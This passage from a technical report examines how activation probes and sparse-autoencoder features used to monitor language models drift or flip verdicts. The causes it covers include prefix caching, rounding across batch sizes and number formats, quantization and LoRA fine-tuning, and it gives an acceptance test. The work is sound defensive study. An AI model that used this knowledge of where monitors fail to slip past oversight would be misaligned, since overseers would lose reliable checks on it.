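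The developer tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B, and supplies a script that reproduces the main numbers from saved results. The script therefore checks the calculation but not the original measurements. The 94.4% figure also depends on the workload. It is what one would expect if 17 of every 18 tokens were in the shared prefix, and it would be lower with shorter prefixes.

The missing positions matter most in long conversations and agent tasks, where the cached text includes earlier user messages and tool outputs. A monitor that averages the activations it receives could score the same prompt differently on the first and second requests. If the probe scores each token separately, an operator might avoid recomputing by saving the scores alongside the cache. Developers may not notice the problem while fitting a probe because, according to vLLM's developers, extracting activations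 from vLLM used to require turning prefix caching off.

### Scores from a longer pipeline

Even if the activations are correct, a reading can depend on other choices in the pipeline. Developers often use language models to explain what a sparse autoencoder's features respond to. One model sees texts that activate a feature and writes an explanation, and another scores how well the explanation predicts the feature's activations. At the machine-learning conference ICML, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested the stability of these scores on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B with four metrics:

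- Simulation is the correlation between the activations that the scoring model predicts and the actual ones.
- Detection is the AUROC for telling texts that activate the feature from random texts.
- Fuzzing is the AUROC for judging whether highlighted tokens fit the explanation.
- Purity measures how consistently the strongest activations fall on texts that express the explained concept.

The researchers varied the source of the texts, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the explanation and the explanation's wording. They compared the variance this produced with the variance between three autoencoder architectures. In their full table, architecture accounts for at most 3% of the variance in seven of the eight combinations of metric and model, and for 15% in detection on Apertus-8B. Pipeline choices account for the rest. The main text gives somewhat different shares. For example,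 it attributes 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M to the random draw, while the table gives 50%.

The shares in the table add up to about 100% without counting differences between features. They therefore show that pipeline choices accounted for more of the variance than architecture did, but they don't show that the scores are mostly noise. Some of the variance between text sources may also be real, since a feature can be specific to one kind of text.

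For one feature, five random draws produced nearly identical explanations, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Averages can hide this instability. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the draws, but stable differences between features explained only about 18% of the variance in individual scores. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance. A developer who uses these scores to choose a monitor's features could therefore get a different monitor by repeating the procedure.

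### An acceptance test for a new tool

A developer can find most of these errors by running the old and new tools on the same few hundred prompts, in the format the production service uses. The prompts should vary in length and cover the situations where the monitor will be used. Mishra and colleagues checked each model's setup before their experiments, but the test prompt for their reasoning model never triggered the markers around its reasoning, so they couldn't confirm how the model behaved there.

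The test starts with one request at a time, no prefix caching, and the old number format. Running the old tool twice shows how much variation to expect without any change. For each prompt, the change in score is

s′ − s = Σ wⱼ(h′ⱼ − hⱼ) / dⱼ

where h and h′ are the old and new activations and dⱼ is the stored deviation. The individual terms show which coordinates are responsible.

| Step | Comparison | What a failure suggests |
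|---|---|---|
| 1 | Token codes, in order | An extra token at the start suggests a doubled start token. A difference at the end suggests a missing turn marker. A block of extra tokens suggests a default system prompt. |
| 2 | Number of activations, their length, and any infinite or undefined values | Missing activations suggest caching, and extra ones suggest padding. Infinite values suggest an unsuitable storage format. |
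| 3 | Each new activation against every layer from the old tool | A match with a neighbouring layer suggests a numbering error. A high cosine without a match suggests a running sum that lacks the latest output. Coordinates that average zero suggest centred weights. A scale that varies by token suggests normalisation. |
| 4 | Scores and verdicts, prompt by prompt | An equal shift in every score suggests a fixed offset or a lost bias. Scattered differences suggest another token or pooling rule. |
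| 5 | The same prompts in batches of mixed length | Errors only in shorter prompts suggest padding. Scores attached to the wrong prompts suggest an indexing error. |
| 6 | The same prompt twice, with prefix caching on | A change only in the second reading suggests that the probe needs positions the engine no longer computes. |
| 7 | The full production settings | Missing or repeated activations suggest a hook that doesn't fire. Small scattered differences suggest rounding. |
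| 8 | Recall and false-positive rate on labelled examples, at the stored threshold | A failure after the other steps pass suggests that the examples differ from those used to set the threshold. |

The labelled examples come last because they are the least useful for finding the cause. A poor result can occur even if neither the model nor the tool has changed. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but on the same four models those thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark.

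## Changing batch size, number format or hardware

Even a correct extraction tool won't reproduce the old activations exactly if the model now runs in larger batches, in another number format or on another chip. The weights and text are the same, but computers round the result of almost every operation, and each of these changes affects the rounding.

### Why the same weights give different activations

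A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a mantissa that holds the digits. Inference software mainly uses three formats.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Gap between neighbouring numbers just above 1 | Largest finite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

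The gap between neighboring representable numbers grows with their size, so rounding changes a number by at most a roughly fixed fraction of its value.

Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1.0 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In float32, the two orders give the same result for these numbers, but their results for 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 differ in the last digits.

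Each coordinate of an activation comes from sums with thousands of terms. A kernel, a small program that runs on a GPU, computes such a sum in pieces and adds the results together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the split depends on the batch, the group of requests that the engine processes together. With one request in the batch, two processors share a sum of four numbers and compute (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, there is enough work for each processor to handle whole sums, so it computes a + b + c + d from left to right. The two results can differ in the last digits.

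In a live service, the batch size varies with traffic. Willison (2025), quoting a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives this variation as the main reason hosted models answer the same prompt differently at different times. According to the post, this variation also affects models served from CPUs or TPUs (Google's AI chips).

The differences are usually reproducible, even though they look random to a user. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that repeated runs on NVIDIA hardware gave identical bits when the GPU model, software versions, number format, number of GPUs and batch size were fixed. The text of the other requests in the batch made no difference. The only exceptions came from certain kernels for integer-compressed weights, in which parallel processes add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. An operator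 who logs the batch size at every step can therefore usually reproduce a disputed score exactly.

### When a disturbance flips a verdict

Write the score as w·h + b, with the stored standardisation folded into w and b, and let t be the threshold. If a new configuration adds a disturbance δ to the activation, the score changes by w·δ. The verdict can flip only if

|w·δ| > |w·h + b − t|

so the change must be larger than the score's distance from the threshold. It must also go in the right direction.

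An activation with 4,096 coordinates of typical size 1 has length √4096 = 64, so a relative disturbance of 0.01 has length 0.64. If the weight vector w has length 1 and the disturbance δ points in a random direction, w·δ is typically 0.64/√4096 = 0.01. If δ points exactly along w, the score moves by 0.64, 64 times as much.

The random case is optimistic. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a probe may well read along a high-variance direction. Khatri found that, among the 50 directions in which the data varied most, the noise also tended to be larger where the data varied more, with a median rank correlation of 0.88. Rounding would produce this pattern, since its errors grow with the numbers. Suppose a probe's scores have a standard deviation of 10. A random disturbance of 0.01 is only 0.1% of that spread, but if the noise is fully proportional to the data's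 spread, the score typically moves by 0.1, or 1%. The rank correlation doesn't establish that the noise is proportional, because it compares only the order of the directions.

Standardisation can worsen the effect of rounding. If a coordinate averages 100 with a standard deviation of 1, bfloat16 can store it only in steps of 0.5, or half a standard deviation.

The expected number of flips depends on how many scores lie near the threshold. An upward change of size a flips the inputs whose scores lie within a below the threshold, and a downward change does the same above it. For small changes, this gives

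flip rate ≈ f(t) × (average size of w·δ)

where f(t) is the density of scores at the threshold. If the scores follow a normal distribution with the threshold at its centre, a typical disturbance of 1% of their spread flips about 0.3% of verdicts. For a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold lies far out in the tail of the negatives, and only about 0.02% of their verdicts flip. Out of 10,000 harmless prompts, such a monitor flags about 100. The disturbance would remove about one of these flags and add about one new one.

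### Frozen probes under nine configurations

Khatri's September 2026 study measured the effect directly on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Khatri ran each model in every combination of three batch sizes (4, 8 and 16) and the three number formats, recording activations at four depths and four token positions (the last prompt token and the fifth, tenth and twentieth generated tokens). Some probes classified film reviews as positive or negative, and others classified text messages as spam or ordinary. They included logistic regressions and neural networks with one or three hidden layers. Khatri trained each probe at batch size 4 in one format, froze it, and applied it under the other configurations. Excluding Gemma in float16 left 768 probes.

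In bfloat16, changing the batch size moved the typical prompt activation by 0.5% to 1.3% of its length, depending on the model. In float16 it moved about an eighth as far, which matches float16's three extra mantissa bits over bfloat16 (2³ = 8). In float32, nearly all of Llama's and Qwen's prompt activations stayed identical to the last bit, and Gemma's typically changed by less than one part in a million.

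The noise had no consistent direction. If larger batches pushed activations steadily one way, the distance between batch sizes 4 and 16 would equal the sum of the distances from 4 to 8 and from 8 to 16. In all 224 comparisons in the 16-bit formats, it was closer to their average than to their sum. Rounding therefore behaves like random error in the score rather than the constant offsets that a wrong read point can cause, so choosing a new threshold would not restore the old verdicts.

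Khatri measured flips by comparing the classifications that last-layer probes, trained in float32, gave the same text in two runs. At the last prompt token, 0.076% of classifications flipped, or about one in 1,300. When only the batch size changed in bfloat16, the rate was 0.14%, about half the rate from the rough calculation above. The lower rate is plausible because a probe that separates two classes well has few scores near its threshold.

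In float32, changing the batch size flipped none of 201,960 verdicts. That total counts the same 1,870 texts repeatedly, across three models, three probe types, four positions and three pairs of batch sizes. The lack of flips is unsurprising for Llama and Qwen at the prompt, because the probes received practically identical numbers across batch sizes.

Khatri found an overall flip rate of 2.76% at the twentieth generated token. The rate was 0.15% when the two runs had the same token at every recorded position and 12.9% when they had diverged. Diverged cases made up about a fifth of the total but accounted for about 96% of the flips.

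| Difference between the two runs | Flips at the prompt | Runs with different tokens at position 20 | Flips at token 20, same tokens | Flips at token 20, diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in float32 | 0% | 0% | 0% | No cases |
| Batch size, in float16 | 0.018% | 3.6% | 0.040% | 15.8% |
| Batch size, in bfloat16 | 0.143% | 25.1% | 0.283% | 13.2% |
| float32 against float16 | 0.012% | 4.7% | 0.028% | 13.3% |
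| float32 against bfloat16 | 0.117% | 31.7% | 0.235% | 12.9% |
| bfloat16 against float16 | 0.102% | 29.7% | 0.255% | 12.5% |

The configuration mainly affects how often the text diverges. Once the text has diverged, the flip rate is similar in every row. Some flips in the "same tokens" column may also come from different text, because Khatri recorded only four positions and two runs could have differed briefly between those positions.

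When two runs generate different text, a flip in the verdict may be correct if the monitor judges the model's reply, because different replies may deserve different verdicts. In Khatri's tasks, the label belonged to the prompt, so both runs had the same correct answer. The probes were about as accurate on diverged text as on matching text.

### Why the next token is more fragile than the verdict

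Changing the batch size in bfloat16 flipped 0.14% of probe verdicts at the prompt, but it changed the model's next token in 2.1% of cases, about 15 times as often. A probe's verdict flips only when its score crosses a threshold, and most scores are far from it. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each of more than 100,000 possible tokens. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, so a small numerical change can alter the choice when the top two logits are very close.

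In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. These probabilities imply that the gap between the two logits changed by about 0.125, which is the size of one bfloat16 rounding step for a logit between 16 and 32.

Once two runs differ by one token, the model is processing different text in each, and the runs rarely match again. Reasoning models are more likely to diverge because they write long chains of thought before answering. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a set of mathematics problems under 12 configurations, varying the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the batch size. The text diverged on over 90% of the problems in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in float32. A monitor that reads long reasoning in bfloat16 is therefore likely to receive different text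 when the same request runs again.

Near-ties also affect monitors that classify an input by its nearest neighbours, the stored examples with the closest activations. Khatri listed each text's ten nearest neighbours in two runs and divided the number of neighbours on both lists by the number on at least one. In bfloat16, the average overlap at the prompt was 0.95, equivalent to replacing one neighbour for about a quarter of texts. Overlap was lower for smaller neighbourhoods, at 0.942 for the nearest five and 0.959 for the nearest fifty. By the twentieth generated token, the overlap for the nearest five had fallen to 0.435, possibly because both the text and its neighbours had diverged. Khatri didn't test whether the changed neighbours would change a classification. Often they might not, because a replacement can have the same label.

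### Why Gemma in float16 gives no reading

Gemma-3-4B's activations exceed float16's upper limit while the model is running, not just when a tool saves them. Developers have traced the large values to the way the model scales its embeddings, combined with large weights after normalisation. Once a value becomes infinite, a later step such as dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN ("not a number"), which spreads through the rest of the calculation.

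In Khatri's float16 runs of Gemma, every logit and every activation recorded from the middle of the network onwards was NaN. Activations recorded after the third layer were still finite at the prompt, but the model had no valid logits to choose tokens from, so the text it generated was meaningless. Khatri therefore excluded all of Gemma's float16 results. They don't count as flips, because there was no valid second reading to compare with the first.

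### How far the results extend

Production monitors have to classify harder cases than film reviews and spam. At the generated tokens, a new configuration changed accuracy by an average of 0.36 percentage points for film reviews, the harder task, and 0.20 for spam. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate changed by at most 0.34 points. However, the test sets had 804 and 1,066 examples, so that rate allowed at most ten false positives. Khatri also didn't retrain the probes with other random seeds, which would have shown how much accuracy changes with ordinary retraining.

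The hardware comparison is incomplete. The two larger models didn't fit on an NVIDIA L4 GPU in float32, so Khatri ran them in float32 on an A100 and in the other formats on the L4. For these models, any comparison of float32 with a 16-bit format also changes the GPU. The largest accuracy change at the prompt was 0.47 points between runs on the same GPU and 0.38 points between runs on different GPUs, so changing the GPU had no obvious additional effect. But every same-GPU comparison of formats involved bfloat16, the noisiest format, while about half of the comparisons across GPUs didn't, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the GPU.

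Batches of 4 to 16 are small for a production service, but they may not understate the noise. Yuan and colleagues tested batches of 8, 16 and 32 and found that token probabilities varied more with smaller batches, and more with four GPUs than with two. Longer prompts may give steadier results. In Cankaya's tests, batch size no longer affected the processing of prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, apparently because the software then used the same kernels for every batch size. Khatri padded the prompts to only 128 tokens.

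Prompt length may also explain why Khatri and Cankaya seem to disagree about the effect of batch size. For Gemma in Khatri's study, changing the batch size in bfloat16 disturbed activations slightly more than converting the model from float32 did. Cankaya ranks number format among the largest sources of difference, followed by the attention software and the GPU model, and puts batch size in the lowest group. But Cankaya typically used sequences of 10,000 tokens, and at that length batch size matters less for prompts.

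A software update can change activations more than anything in Khatri's grid. When Cankaya moved Qwen2.5-7B from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, activations changed by 1% to 5% of their length. Moving from 12.8 to 12.9 did not change them. If a 5% change affects scores in proportion, the monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would lose about five of its 100 false alarms and gain about five new ones.

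Activations can also depend on how the engine divides up the text. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an engine's attention kernels group additions differently when it processes 100 tokens at once and then generates 50 one at a time than when it processes all 150 together. Developers often record training activations by processing finished conversations in one pass, whereas a live monitor reads activations during generation. The activations it reads can therefore differ slightly from those recorded for training, even when the text and batch size are the same. In the same study, changing only the load on the SGLang engine changed the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

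The evidence has a bigger gap for mixture-of-experts models. Each of their layers contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When two experts score almost equally, a rounding error could change which one the router picks, causing a larger change in the activations before the probe reads them, even at the prompt. Cankaya got identical results from repeated runs of several such models, but under the same conditions each time, so this doesn't show how they respond to a new batch size. *Variational Routing* (2026) found that noise scaled at 0.005 of the average embedding length sharply reduced the stability of expert choices. The description implies noise of this size in every coordinate, which in a model with 2,048 coordinates would total about 23% of the embedding's length. That is much larger than Khatri's disturbance of 0.01, so the test doesn't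 show how routers respond to ordinary rounding.

There is even less evidence on other hardware. *TOPLOC* (2025) checks remote inference by comparing the 128 largest values in the last hidden layer, and the check remained reliable across GPU types, numbers of GPUs and attention kernels, but a probe may put much of its weight on smaller coordinates. Cankaya tested only NVIDIA hardware. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) cites earlier work in which the choice of CPU instructions changed a model's outputs. None of these studies applied a frozen probe on TPUs or AMD chips, so an operator who moves a monitor to either has to measure its flip rate directly.

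### Making results independent of the batch

A batch-invariant kernel always splits a sum into the same parts and adds them in the same order, regardless of how many requests are in the batch. In the example with four numbers, it computes (a + b) + (c + d) every time. If every step of the model has this property, the same prompt gives the same activations and, with greedy decoding, the same text under any load.

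Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't use the fastest method for each batch size. Zhao and colleagues measured one generation step for a batch of 32 requests at 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels and 88.4 with batch-invariant ones. *LLM-42* (2026) found that if one request out of 11 needed reproducible output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and throughput fell by 56%. Using these kernels only for a few sensitive conversations therefore still slows every request batched with them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode, and recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

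Newer methods are faster. Zhao and colleagues keep the standard kernels but process each prompt alone and pad every generation batch to the same size, which cut the step to 32.6 milliseconds. Xin and colleagues keep many of the fast kernels and fix only the choices that depend on the batch. On Llama-3.1-70B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, each running on four GPUs, their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per generated token as the standard engines. It has to be tuned for each workload, and its outputs stay the same only as long as the tuned settings do.

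These methods don't make different systems produce the same results. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee excludes changes in hardware, kernel version, number format and the number of GPUs that share a calculation. Switching on a batch-invariant mode also changes the kernels, so the operator should compare scores before and after.

Other remedies change the number format. Yuan and colleagues store weights in bfloat16 but convert them to float32 for each calculation. This kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than running entirely in float32. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) recomputes only the model's final step in float32, and only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. On 100 mathematics problems, this raised the share of outputs that were identical across formats by 3 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model and GPU.

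For a monitor that reads only the prompt, flip rates near 0.1% rarely justify slowing down the whole service. For a monitor that reads generated text, Khatri suggests a less computationally demanding option, which is to pass the finished text through the model again under fixed conditions and apply the probe to those activations. The same text then always gets the same verdict, but this requires an extra pass. The model may still write a different reply the next time, and the monitor can't stop a reply partway through because it runs only after the reply is complete.

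## Compressing, fine-tuning or distilling the model

Compression, fine-tuning and distillation alter the trained weights, so the model would compute different activations from the same prompt even with perfect arithmetic. Changes to the batch, number format or chip don't alter the trained weights.

### How each update alters the weights

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. The simplest method is round-to-nearest, which picks a step size for each row of a weight matrix so that the largest weight just fits, then rounds every weight in the row to a whole number of steps. With b bits, the step size s and the rounded weight ŵ are

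s = max|w| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

ŵ = s × round(w / s)

Suppose a row of weights contains 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04. In 4 bits, the step size s is 0.1 and the row becomes 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. In 8 bits, s is about 0.0055 and the row becomes 0.700, −0.309, 0.121 and 0.039. One large weight can increase the rounding error in the rest of its row. If the first weight were 7.0, the 4-bit step size would be 1.0 and the other three weights would all become 0.

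More careful methods limit this damage. NF4 gives each small block of weights its own scale and spaces its 16 levels to suit the bell-shaped distribution weights usually have. As GPTQ rounds weights, it adjusts the remaining ones to offset the rounding errors. AWQ protects the weights that multiply large activations. SmoothQuant makes it practical to round both weights and activations to 8 bits, a format called W8A8.

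Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter has rank 16, A and B together contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. An engine can apply the adapter separately at run time, or a developer can merge it in advance by adding BA to W. The two versions differ only in rounding. QLoRA compresses W to NF4, then trains the adapter on top of the compressed model.

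Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, DeepSeek made small reasoning models by fine-tuning existing base models on about 800,000 samples curated with its large model R1.

A small adapter can affect a probe more than rounding every weight does. Rounding errors point in many different directions and partly cancel, while training repeatedly moves the weights in directions that lower the loss. Training can therefore shift activations in a similar way for every prompt, and that shift may line up with the probe's weights.

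### Frozen monitors after twelve updates

Duan's benchmark is the broadest test of frozen probes after such updates. It tests four monitors on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The harmfulness monitor detects harmful prompts, and the privacy monitor detects personal information. The high-stakes monitor separates synthetic prompts about serious situations from those about trivial ones. The refusal monitor separates XSTest's unsafe prompts from its safe ones.

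For each monitor, Duan trained five probes at each of six layers, with a different subsample of the training data for each probe. Duan then froze the probes and applied them after twelve updates: five kinds of quantization, three LoRA adapters, merged versions of the same three adapters, and one QLoRA adapter. The LoRA adapters were trained for general instruction-following, safe refusals and removing personal information. Three of the quantized formats were unavailable for Gemma, which left 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and subsample.

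| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and NF4 quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Fine-tuning damaged probes at most of the six depths, while quantization had little effect at any of them. This difference appears within each model and for any cut-off between 0.03 and 0.07 for the drop in AUROC. At a cut-off of 0.05, LoRA and merged LoRA gave different results in only three combinations, so the damage comes from the new weights and not from how the engine applies them.

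The comparison between LoRA and QLoRA is less clear because the QLoRA row contains only a safety adapter, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of training. Part of the gap could therefore come from the safety training rather than the compressed base model.

The percentages are also based on fewer independent cases than the table suggests. The 240 QLoRA combinations come from one recipe on two models, with four monitors, six layers and five overlapping training samples. As a partial check, Duan trained the safety LoRA adapter with three random seeds, and the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024 between seeds.

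### Why privacy probes lost the most

The four monitors differed widely. The last column below is a rough estimate of how much of the separation between the two classes each monitor lost. Solving the earlier AUROC formula for λ/σ, the distance between the classes' average scores divided by the spread within a class, gives a measure known as d′:

d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

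| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Approximate separation lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 31% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 12% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 8% |

AUROC exaggerates the differences in how much the monitors degraded because it changes slowly near 1. If every monitor lost a fifth of its separation (d′), the privacy monitor's AUROC would fall by about 0.053, which counts as a large drop, while the refusal monitor's would fall by only 0.018. Measured by d′, the harmfulness, high-stakes and refusal monitors lost similar amounts, but the privacy monitor still lost far more.

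These figures also understate the effect of fine-tuning, because a third of each monitor's combinations involve quantization, which caused only 16 of the 768 large drops. At least 344 of the privacy monitor's 420 fine-tuning combinations (82%) must therefore have produced large drops, compared with at most 12% for the refusal monitor.

Duan suggests two reasons for the privacy monitor's fragility. First, the monitor detects specific details, such as an actual phone number, in otherwise matched text, and fine-tuning may displace such details more easily than a broad property like harmfulness. Second, two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model to rewrite text containing personal information. However, three of the seven trained it in safe refusals and the refusal monitor remained stable, so training on a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the related monitor.

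In most cases the information had not disappeared. In 42 combinations, new probes that Duan trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. If a frozen probe had fallen from 0.85 to 0.75, for example, a new one would typically reach about 0.848. A new probe could succeed by finding a different cue, so this test alone doesn't prove that the old signal had moved. But Duan also restored frozen probes by mapping the new activations back towards the old ones without labels, which would be hard if the old signal had vanished.

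Monitors applied to the model's replies may degrade more than those applied to prompts. In a smaller test with 12 combinations, probes on replies lost 0.082 in AUROC, while probes on prompts lost 0.030.

### Compression that does break a probe

In *ProbeX*, frozen probes survived 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ, 8-bit floating-point weights, and 8-bit storage of the attention cache. But with plain 4-bit round-to-nearest, a privacy probe at layer 20 lost 0.23 in AUROC, so the quantization method matters as well as the number of bits.

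ProbeX includes a check for this kind of failure. It takes the difference between the average activations of the positive and negative examples, m, and measures its cosine with the frozen probe's weights, w. Dividing by the same cosine in the uncompressed model gives

retention = cos(w, m_new) / cos(w, m_old)

The check works because w·m is the gap between the classes' average scores. In the toy monitor, dividing each stored weight by its stored deviation gives w = (0.75, −1.6, 0.125) for raw activations. The class averages differ by m = (3.0, −0.6, 1.5), so positives score about 3.4 higher than negatives on average. If compression changed m to (1.5, 0.7, 1.5), the classes would still be well apart, but the score gap would shrink to 0.19 and retention would be 0.09.

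Retention fell to about zero when compression broke the probe, and it separated broken from intact probes perfectly across 53 combinations. That result is optimistic because the developer validated the check on the same data that suggested it. The check also misses a shift that affects every score equally, because subtracting one class average from the other cancels it. It needs no new labels during operation but does need stored labelled examples to compute the averages. An operator who has those examples can also directly measure AUROC and the error rates at the stored threshold.

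Plain rounding doesn't always do this much damage. An experiment on Qwen3-4B tested three frozen linear probes on identical transcripts after round-to-nearest compression. One probe predicted whether the model was about to use a tool that ends the conversation, another detected high frustration, as judged by a separate language model, and a control probe identified the type of task.

| Weights | AUROC for ending the conversation | AUROC for frustration | AUROC for task type |
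|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.987 | 0.842 | 0.992 |
| 8-bit | 0.987 | 0.842 | 0.993 |
| 4-bit | 0.985 | 0.835 | 0.991 |
| 3-bit | 0.936 | 0.745 | 0.991 |

At 8 and 4 bits, accuracy at the original threshold barely changed either. At 3 bits, the accuracy of the probe for ending the conversation fell by 15 percentage points, although its AUROC fell by only 0.05. Much of this loss therefore came from a general shift in the scores, which a new threshold could correct. The 3-bit model was hardly usable anyway, because its share of invalid outputs had risen by 63 percentage points.

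The same experiment shows why an operator should compare scores on fixed text. When the 4-bit model read transcripts written by the original model, its activations moved 0.14 along a direction associated with distress. They moved by up to 0.18 along random directions on the same text, so the shift was no larger than general numerical drift. When the 4-bit model wrote its own replies, the shift was 0.53, so most of the change on live conversations came from differences in the text.

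### Features are more fragile than probes

Compression can disturb the features of a sparse autoencoder more than these probe results suggest. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, applied a frozen autoencoder to two models before and after round-to-nearest compression. Duan correlated each feature's two sets of activations across the same 200,000 to 500,000 tokens and counted a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9. The last column shows the change in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so a negative change is an improvement.

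| Weights | Pythia-70M features that survived | Gemma-2-2B features that survived | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 98.3% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7-bit | 86.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6-bit | 62.4% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5-bit | 38.0% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4-bit | 14.5% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

The share of features that survived depends on the correlation cut-off. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80% survived with a cut-off of 0.8 and 44% with a cut-off of 0.95. Most of the others had become less precise but still responded to similar text. None of Gemma's active features had a correlation below 0.5 at 6 bits.

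The 7-bit row is Duan's main evidence that perplexity can miss damage, since perplexity improved while nearly a fifth of the model's features fell below the cut-off. With longer context, perplexity improved at 6 bits too. However, the uncompressed model's perplexity was 459 in the main test and 46 with longer context, both far above what a working model of this size normally achieves on ordinary text. Something in the set-up, possibly a missing start token, may have impaired the model before compression. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about models that work normally. The feature correlations don't depend on the perplexity calculation, although the same problem could have affected the activations used to compute them.

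*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for methods that round activations instead of weights. It tests which features account for the damage by restoring selected ones to their full-precision values. This can't serve as a repair, because it requires running the uncompressed model as well.

A monitor built on a few features is more vulnerable to this damage than a linear probe, whose errors partly cancel across thousands of coordinates. Spanioli and David's on-off rules use about four features each. If compression flipped the on-off state of each of four features on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, at least one would flip on about 19% of inputs. Such a rule can also give different results even when a feature's activations before and after compression have a correlation of 1, for example if the activations all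 double but the rule's cut-off doesn't change.

Developers can reduce this risk by choosing features that sometimes activate strongly. In Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of the features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. Largely the same features were vulnerable when Duan removed small weights instead of rounding them. This suggests that weak features are vulnerable to small disturbances in general.

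Fine-tuning affects features too. Tsatsos reviews earlier work in which researchers applied an autoencoder trained on a base model to the chat model made from it. They replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and scored how well the model still predicted text, on a scale from 0% (activations erased) to 100% (activations intact). On Mistral-7B, the autoencoder trained on the base model scored 98.85% and one trained on the chat model scored 99.01%.

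The base model's autoencoder and the chat model's own both look nearly perfect when compared with erasing a layer, because erasing a layer is so destructive. The base model's autoencoder explained only 61% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69% for the chat model's own. The comparison left out a few activations of extreme size, such as those of start tokens, which the autoencoders failed to reconstruct. On the first version of Gemma 2B, the base model's autoencoder failed to transfer to the chat model, apparently because chat training had changed the weights unusually strongly.

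Even when reconstruction works, a feature may respond to different text after fine-tuning. Tsatsos cites a comparison across three model families in which base autoencoders reconstructed chat activations 7% to 8% worse and their features fired in different patterns. A stored explanation of a feature can therefore become wrong while the autoencoder still reconstructs activations well. One alternative is a crosscoder, which learns a single set of features for the base and fine-tuned models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses one to trace which concepts change or appear during chat training.

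### A rotated direction that still separates the classes

Tsatsos's results on probes seem to contradict Duan's. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, using XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, and applied them to two successors of each model: a DeepSeek reasoning model made by distillation and the developer's own chat model. Each test used types of prompt that were not in the probe's training data.

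Tsatsos also measured how far the safety direction had rotated in each successor. This direction runs from the average activation on safe prompts to the average activation on unsafe ones.

| Base model | AUROC on the base model | Distilled: change | Distilled: rotation | Chat: change | Chat: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
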